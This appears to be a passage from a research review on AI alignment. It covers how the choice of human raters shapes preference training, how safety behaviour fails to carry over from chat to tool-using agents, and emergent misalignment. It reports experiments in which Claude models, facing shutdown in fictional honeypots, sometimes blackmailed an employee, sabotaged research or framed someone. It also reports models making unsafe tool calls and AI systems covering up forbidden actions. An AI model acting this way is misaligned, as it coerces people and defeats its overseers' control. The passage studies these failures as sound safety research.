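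In late 2023, each PRISM participant held up to six conversations with language models drawn from a set of 21. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a scale from 1 to 100 with the numbers hidden. Kirk and colleagues then drew random panels from the US participants, identified each panel's favourite model, and measured how well that model suited everyone else.

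Smaller panels were more likely to choose a model that people liked less. Panels of 100 men served the US sample worse than representative panels of 100 did. Panels of 100 white people served the whole sample slightly better than representative panels did, but served non-white participants worse.

These panels chose among existing models, whereas Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) trained new ones on PRISM in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*. They selected a panel of 145 raters to match US adults on seven characteristics, including age, ethnicity and religion. They trained every model for the same number of steps. GPT-5.2 then judged the models' answers against 75 rules that a broadly representative group of about 1,000 US adults helped write.

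| Trained on | Pairs | Raters | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| All PRISM raters | 57,750 | 1,394 | 2 |
| PRISM's own US sample | 9,541 | 230 | 12 |
| The matched panel | 5,737 | 145 | 20 |

The panel's model beat the model trained on all raters in 61.8% of comparisons, with a tenth of the data. This seems to support choosing raters well, though the three models also rank in order of their number of passes through the data. When Sana and colleagues retrained the models on the two smaller sets for fewer steps, so that all three models' weights changed by similar amounts, the order stayed the same.

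Another of their results suggests that representativeness contributed little. They trained a model on all the pairs, weighting each rater by the chance of being selected for such a panel. On average, this gives the same training objective as the panel, but the weighted model beat the unweighted one in only 52.0% of comparisons. Only 56 of the panel's 145 members were from the US.

### Whether raters' views show up in the model

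Ryan and colleagues compared four chat models with the earlier versions they were trained from. In one test, the models read transcripts of a word-guessing game and had to name the secret word. Before chat training, they did about equally badly with American, Indian and Nigerian speakers of English. Afterwards they did better with all three, but the gap between dialects grew from about 1 percentage point to as much as 17.1.

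The models also answered 245 survey questions that pollsters had asked in seven countries. The table shows how much more closely Llama 2's answers matched American opinion than opinion elsewhere.

| Compared with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3% | 4.5% |
| China | 1.4% | 3.1% |
| Nigeria | −2.5% | 3.5% |

There was no significant change relative to Germany or Australia.

The study can't show that American raters caused the dialect gap. GPT-4 supplied the preferences for three of the four chat models, and most of the gap appeared before preference training, when the models learned to imitate example answers. Llama 2 Chat did learn from human preferences, but Meta hasn't released the version from just before that step, so the study couldn't isolate the effect of those preferences.

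A reward model's bias also doesn't always pass to the language model trained with it. When Ryan and colleagues had the Starling reward model rank countries, its ranking had a correlation of 0.93 with a 2017 poll of Americans. The language model did not adopt that ranking, perhaps because few training requests asked for opinions about countries.

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested more directly how the choice of raters affects a model. They had 1,095 people in the US and Germany rate answers to gender-related requests, then trained seven models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups. Training on women's ratings produced answers about 3.5 percentage points less toxic than training on men's. Models trained on liberal raters' ratings scored about 5 points higher on emotional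 awareness than those trained on conservative raters' ratings, and the gap between models trained on white and Black raters' ratings was about the same, with the former scoring higher.

These differences are consistent but small. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 24 points, about seven times the difference between women's and men's ratings. Members of the same group also disagreed a lot about toxicity. Agreement within each group was 0.33 to 0.44, on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

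### Choosing between four similar answers

Varied raters are not enough if the answers they choose between are all alike. Suppose a religious rater sees four secular replies to the message about a loss. The rater may pick the shortest or the warmest, so the reward model learns about length or warmth but not about religion, however many religious people take part.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between answers written to express traditional or secular values, and to emphasize security ("survival") or personal autonomy ("self-expression"). Preferences varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular and self-expression values. Only 41% of the participants fell within the range of the models' scores.

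Developers usually generate each candidate answer independently, using one or more models. The researchers instead asked a single model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values".

| Sets of four with at least one answer that is | Drawn independently | Written together |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 15% | 60% |
| Focused on security | 30% | 53% |

They then tried to train models towards each of the four values, using requests from PRISM. GPT-4o acted as the rater and always chose the answer closest to the desired value. When the answers were drawn independently, the fine-tuned models won only about half of their comparisons with the original model, the rate expected if training had no effect. When the answers were written to differ, the fine-tuned models won about 70–90%.

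The same AI judge chose the training answers and scored the results, so the exact win rates may not match people's judgments. But the artificial rater's preferences were clear, so the failure came mainly from the answers it had to choose between. Answers from 21 models were also less useful than varied answers from one model. As with the chest X-ray collections, the number of sources did not reliably show how varied the data were.

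### Training for one country at a time

If groups want different things, a developer could train a separate model for each. In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026), Oh, Deepak and colleagues further trained a general reward model on PRISM choices, separately for each of seven countries. Average accuracy in predicting the choices of new people from the same country rose from 58.6% to 62.1%. Accuracy rose by 9 points in Mexico but fell by 2 in South Africa.

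The comparison doesn't include a model trained on the same number of PRISM choices from other countries, so some of the gain may come from learning what PRISM's conversations are like. Even a larger model trained on people from all countries correctly predicts only 64% of new participants' choices, according to *PEBS* (2026). Some errors probably come from near-ties between answers, and others from people wanting different things.

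*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) draws on an international values survey whose national samples are more representative than groups of online workers. Language models turned the answers of 100 people from each of 20 countries into about 500,000 pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Models trained on one country's pairs moved 16–28% closer to that country's profile from a separate study of cultural values. Evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan judged the trained models' answers more typical of their country 66% of the time.

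But the models for different countries showed only about 18% of the variation found between the countries' real profiles. Much of the improvement could therefore come from a change that brought the model closer to all five countries tested. Scoring the Indian model against Japan's profile, and the Japanese model against India's, would show how much of the improvement was specific to each country. Training models to imitate the preferred replies, instead of using DPO, preserved 30% of the variation, so at least part of the loss came from the training method.

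### Where groups agree

Many judgments are widely shared, which limits how much it matters that they were collected from one group. In PRISM's survey, participants rated the importance of factual, fluent and helpful answers at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average, with fairly little spread. They disagreed far more about whether a model should reflect their own values, with an average of 54 and a standard deviation of 26.

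Ali and colleagues tested whether gender, age, politics or ethnicity affected five kinds of rating, and found significant differences in only seven of the 20 comparisons. Toxicity ratings differed significantly only by gender. Oh and colleagues found that their general reward model already correctly predicted between half and two thirds of each country's training choices. Training only on the remaining choices reduced accuracy to 46.9%, worse than guessing, because the model no longer reflected preferences that the country shared with everyone else.

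*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) collected 23,000 judgments from 550 raters about which of two actions was better in everyday situations. Raters from different demographic groups chose the action that showed a given trait at similar rates. Two groups can favour a trait equally often overall and still disagree about individual situations, so the similar rates are only limited evidence that the groups agree.

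How much agreement a study finds also depends on its questions. *PluriHarms* (2026) criticises earlier safety datasets, including PRISM, for not systematically seeking out divisive cases. The criticism fits PRISM less well, because PRISM asked participants to spend two thirds of their conversations on personal values or controversial subjects. It may therefore exaggerate disagreement compared with everyday use. Where nearly everyone agrees on the right response, such as refusing to help with a murder, a narrow group of raters may be good enough. More ratings from that group would then reduce the sampling error, as they do in diagnosis.

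### Averaging, personalising or writing down principles

When people disagree, a developer can train one model on the average preference. If groups A and B are equally large, 55% of people prefer the first answer, so the model gives it to everyone. Weighting the raters to match the population makes that average fairer, but the other 45% still get an answer they didn't prefer. In PRISM's US sample, people picked even the most popular model at most 45% of the time when it appeared with three others.

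How ratings are combined matters too. Ali and colleagues found that training on the average rating of each answer reduced toxicity by 23 points, almost as much as keeping every rating separate. Training on the majority's rating reduced it by 16 points, and training only on answers on which all raters agreed reduced it by 4. This last method discarded most of the data, because raters disagreed on 85% of answers.

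Personalisation gives different people different answers.

| The answer depends on | Satisfied in group A | Satisfied in group B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 40% |
| The user's group | 70% | 60% |
| The individual user | up to 100% | up to 100% |

Personalising answers by group risks stereotyping, and it still fails 30% of group A and 40% of group B. Personalising them by individual requires data about each person, although Barreto and colleagues' model needed only about 30 choices from each artificial user. Both approaches also give up a common standard. Agarwal and colleagues' dataset includes replies that justify bribery or giving men more right to a job than women, because some survey participants held those views. An answer can harm people other than the user who wanted it, so satisfying each user can't be the only aim of safety training.

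A third approach is to train the model on written principles. The 75 rules that Sana and colleagues used came from a project whose participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. People can inspect and debate written rules in a way that they can't with a reward model's scores. But somebody still has to decide who votes, and only Americans voted in this project. General rules also don't specify how to apply them, and people may not want in practice what they endorse in principle. In PRISM, the qualities that participants called important in the survey were only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for choosing an answer.

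## Good conduct trained in one kind of situation, tested in another

Even when people agree on how a model should behave, the model may behave that way only in the kinds of situation its training covered. Most safety training examples are conversations in which a person asks for something and the model answers in text. The model may later work as an *agent*, using tools to send emails, change records or run programs. The populations here are kinds of situation, with chat as the source and work with tools as the target.

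### The same request in chat and with tools

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 384 harmful requests about finance, health care, education and law. Each model received every request both as ordinary chat and in a version with tools that could carry it out. The researchers then used fixed rules to check whether any tool call was unsafe, for example because it opened protected records. Of the requests that a model had refused in chat, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe tool call.

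The model with the lowest rate used a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe, so its low rate may not reflect better judgement. The two versions were also worded differently, and wording rather than tools may explain some of the gap. A useful baseline would be how often a model refuses a request in chat and then complies with a reworded version, also in chat.

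Gupta and colleagues also measured the refusal direction, the internal signal that Oppong and colleagues compared across languages. It was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available. To test whether this caused the failure, Gupta and colleagues restored the signal to its chat level, much like the test that the language study lacked. In most models this prevented only a minority of the unsafe tool calls, mainly by stopping the model from using tools at all, so the weaker signal explains only part of the failure.

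*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) found a similar gap in six leading models of early 2026. In some runs, a model refused the request in its final message after it had already made the forbidden tool call. This happened 219 times even when the model's instructions included a safety reminder, which was roughly 5% of the runs with forbidden requests.

### An email agent with a chance to blackmail

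In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic tried to make good conduct carry over to settings where the company's model, Claude, acts as an agent. Their main tests were three fictional *honeypots*, scenarios that give a model a goal and an unethical way to achieve it. In one, the model handles a company's email and learns that an employee who plans to wipe the model is having an affair. The model can try to stop him by threatening to reveal the affair. The other two offer a chance to sabotage research or to frame someone for a crime.

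Claude 4 models sometimes took these opportunities. Kutasov and colleagues think the main cause was a gap in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chat without tools. They suggest that in an unfamiliar situation, the model relied on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in stories. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in the sabotage scenario when the AI in it had a name other than Claude.

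They also considered whether other parts of the training had encouraged the misconduct. Further *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries answers and training strengthens those that score well, made the models behave better. But these runs used tasks aimed at harmlessness, so the results can't rule out that training for coding or other skills contributed.

### Training on cases like the test

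Kutasov and colleagues first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 invented scenarios with the same structure as the honeypots, keeping only answers in which the model did not take the unethical option. They then produced new answers to the same kind of scenarios, with extra instructions to think about honesty, rules and human oversight. They removed those instructions before training the model on the new answers, which discussed the ethics of the choice more often than the first set did.

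They also built a very different training set, in which the user faces the dilemma and the model gives advice. In one example, a security engineer for a power grid asks how much of the network an automated defence should be able to shut down without human approval. Claude explains the risks on both sides and says the engineer's colleagues, and perhaps regulators, should decide.

Claude wrote these examples from sections of its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should act and why. For each principle, it invented a dilemma, drafted an answer, and then rewrote the answer while referring to the relevant section.

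The table shows how often Sonnet 4 misbehaved, averaged over the three honeypots.

| Added training data | Tokens | Misbehaved |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Cases like the test, plain good answers | 30 million | 15% |
| Cases like the test, answers with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | 3% |
| More cases like the test, answers with ethical reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas, answers not rewritten | – | 19% |
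| Advice on users' dilemmas, rewritten answers | 3 million | 1% |

The advice set worked as well as a set of test-like cases 28 times its size, even though it contained only conversations and the test involved an agent with tools. As with the tissue slides, carefully selecting and preparing the data made up for having much less of it.

The more important difference appeared in a separate automated audit for a wider range of misconduct. Training on cases like the honeypots did not reduce misconduct in the audit, even with 85 million tokens, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. A developer who looked only at the honeypot results would have thought the two models were equally safe.

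Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that Anthropic released, showed a similar pattern. Its training included the invented honeypots, and it almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on the honeypots. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled one.

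### Documents and stories about well-behaved AIs

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on text in which Claude wasn't answering anyone. Some of it was blog posts, academic papers or podcast transcripts that discussed the constitution. The rest was fiction about AIs that behaved well, often in ordinary conversations, and it included the characters' reasons. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail.

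The best mixture of documents and stories lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The starting rate is higher than in the table because these models had received much less safety training. This approach needed far more text than the advice set. One collection of more than 300 million tokens lowered the rate to 25%, and it was still falling as the collection grew to 350 million. The benefit of training on documents about the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning.

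OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a less encouraging result with a similar amount of text. The researchers trained one model on 340 million tokens of documents about AIs that chose the right action, a second on documents about AIs that chose the wrong one, and a third on neither. All three then learned to reason about mathematics and code, without any safety training.

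On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the first model did best and the second did worst, as expected. On more realistic chat tests, the first two usually behaved about equally well, and at least as well as the third. On tests with agents, all three had similar average scores. The documents may therefore have helped on the chat tests by making the models pay more attention to the subject of AI safety, whichever choice the AIs in them made.

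The two teams' results conflict less than they appear to. In OpenAI's blackmail test, the model trained on good examples behaved better than the one trained on bad examples. The teams also trained their models differently. Anthropic's documents came in thousands of subtypes and described one named character, which the model then played in chat training. OpenAI used a single published collection of invented scenarios. Any of these differences could explain why Anthropic's documents had a wider effect.

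### How often good conduct carries over

Members of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, are not optimistic about safety training in general. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also points out that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.

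Lindsey's claim is a general judgement in a statement of research priorities, whereas Kutasov and colleagues report controlled experiments. But their experiments partly support it, because several of the many data sets they tried hardly helped, including the plain good answers and the advice that Claude had not rewritten. The advice set was the best result of a long search, so its success is consistent with Lindsey's description of what often happens. Choosing a data set for its honeypot score also inflates that score somewhat, which is another reason to give the separate audit more weight.

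Training against a single failure can carry over to other tests of the same failure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods against ten failures, such as deception and flattery, one at a time. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used in development and in audits with longer conversations. However, a model that learns to deceive less in new conversations does not have to generalize as far as one that must learn to behave well itself from advice about other people's dilemmas.

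### Bad conduct that spread from narrow data

In 2025, Betley and colleagues showed that training a model on one narrow kind of bad conduct can cause bad conduct in unrelated situations. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. According to the summary in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), the model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answers to questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a set of 48. Researchers call this spread of bad conduct *emergent misalignment*.

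The effect largely disappeared when users in the training examples requested the same kind of code for a security course, so the insecure code alone was not enough to cause it.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect by training models on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. One model, trained on bad car advice, suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. Training on correct advice had no such effect. When the researchers used sets of 6,000 examples that mixed good and bad, mild misalignment appeared once a quarter of the health advice or three quarters of the code was bad.

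Nadaf tested whether a fixed amount of bad data does more harm when it is more varied. Training on bad data from four subjects led to misaligned answers 26.9% of the time, compared with an average of 15.4% when the same amount came from one subject, though that difference could be chance. A harmless mixture of the same size and variety led to misaligned answers only 1.0% of the time, so whether the data were bad mattered far more than how varied they were.

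The misconduct doesn't appear everywhere, either. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes it as broad but uneven across questions. A model that Nadaf tested misbehaved on 58 of 83 prompts and never on the other 25.

### Why a narrow lesson can change a model's character

According to the leading explanation, a model learns in pretraining to imitate many kinds of character, including malicious ones. A malicious character is more likely than a helpful one to give bad advice, so training the model on bad advice makes it more likely to act like a malicious character in other ways too.

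Suppose the odds that a model writes as a malicious character rather than a helpful one are 1 to 99, and the malicious character is ten times as likely to give insecure code without a warning. If the model treated each example of such code as evidence about which character is writing, each would multiply the odds by ten. Three examples would raise them to 1,000 to 99, a probability of 91%. If the code were for a security course, a helpful character would be just as likely to give it, so the odds would stay at 1 to 99. Real training changes a network gradually and doesn't perform this calculation, but the calculation shows why the apparent intention behind the data could matter so much.

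Wang and colleagues found evidence for this explanation inside GPT-4o. They separated its internal activity into 2.1 million features and looked for those that became more active after training on bad advice. The most influential one responded strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

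Nadaf identified a similar internal pattern in a 14-billion-parameter model before any harmful training. Blocking the pattern during training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same dimension left them at 27.5%. But blocking the identified pattern also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself, so it may have removed the model's ability to play a bad character at all. Nadaf also failed to reproduce the effect of the security course. In that model, code presented as teaching material caused at least as much misconduct as ordinary insecure code.

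The explanation may also be incomplete. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful training also damages a model's ability to keep different characters distinct. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found that training models on human-written web documents, many about villains and domination, did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but training them on questions and answers made from the same content did. A model may be more likely to adopt a character when it has to answer as that character.

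Training on good conduct in one subject can also quickly improve conduct in others, at least when it restores what a model had before. Wang and colleagues retrained a model that insecure code had made misaligned, using about 120 examples of secure code, and its misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. Similarly brief training on good health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced them to 0.5%, but that model still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code.

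### Better reasons or more varied situations

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model why some actions are better can be more effective than showing it good actions alone. A simpler explanation is that the more successful training data were more varied. The advice set covered many kinds of dilemma, while the scenarios modelled on the honeypots all had much the same structure.

The advice set was by far the smaller of the two, so the amount of data can't explain its success. The researchers also repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each set and got similar results. They did not isolate the effect of variety in the same way.

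Two of their comparisons show that the content of the answers matters as well as the variety of situations. With the same kind of test-like scenarios, adding ethical reasoning to the answers reduced misconduct from 15% to 3%. With the same advice requests, rewriting the answers reduced it from 19% to 1%. The first comparison is better evidence that the reasons matter, because the model avoided the unethical option in both sets of answers. In the second, rewriting may have improved the advice as well as the reasons for it.

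But reasons don't seem to be enough either. The 85 million tokens of test-like cases also contained ethical reasoning, but they did not improve results on the wider audit. OpenAI's documents explained why the AI had avoided the alternative, but they had little effect on agents. It probably also matters where the reasons appear and in how many kinds of situation.

Anthropic's most direct test of variety gave a smaller benefit. Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more varied background instructions to some of their harmlessness tasks for reinforcement learning, without changing the users' requests. The tools were never useful for the task. Misconduct on the honeypots fell noticeably faster when training included these tasks. Variety may have caused this, but the added tools also made the training look more like the test, much as the GE scans in the Korean stroke data may have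 helped at a hospital with GE machines.

The idea that training selects a character could account for both findings. A plain refusal fits a character that is cautious, obedient or unaware of the opportunity, so training on it does little to favour one that would behave well elsewhere. An answer that explains why blackmail is wrong fits fewer characters. But if every explanation concerns an AI about to be shut down, the model can learn a rule for that situation alone. Kutasov and colleagues similarly hoped that their documents would describe Claude's character in enough detail that training on a few of its traits would bring out the rest.

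Nobody has yet shown that this is why the advice set worked. A direct test would train models on four datasets of equal size, one for each combination of few or many kinds of dilemma and answers with or without reasons, and score the models on the wider audit instead of the honeypots.
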